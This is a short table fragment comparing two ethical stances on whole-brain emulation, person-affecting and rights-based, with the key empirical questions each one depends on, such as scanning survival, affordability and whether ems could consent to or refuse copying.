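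| Person-affecting theorist | Speed up if emulation would save or enrich people who exist now; otherwise protect their incomes first | Whether people survive scanning; how soon most people could afford it; who would own the hardware, land and companies |
| Rights-based objector | Allow no human ems until the law protects them, however long that takes | Whether ems could quit and refuse copying; whether early ems would be damaged; whether volunteers could consent to that risk |
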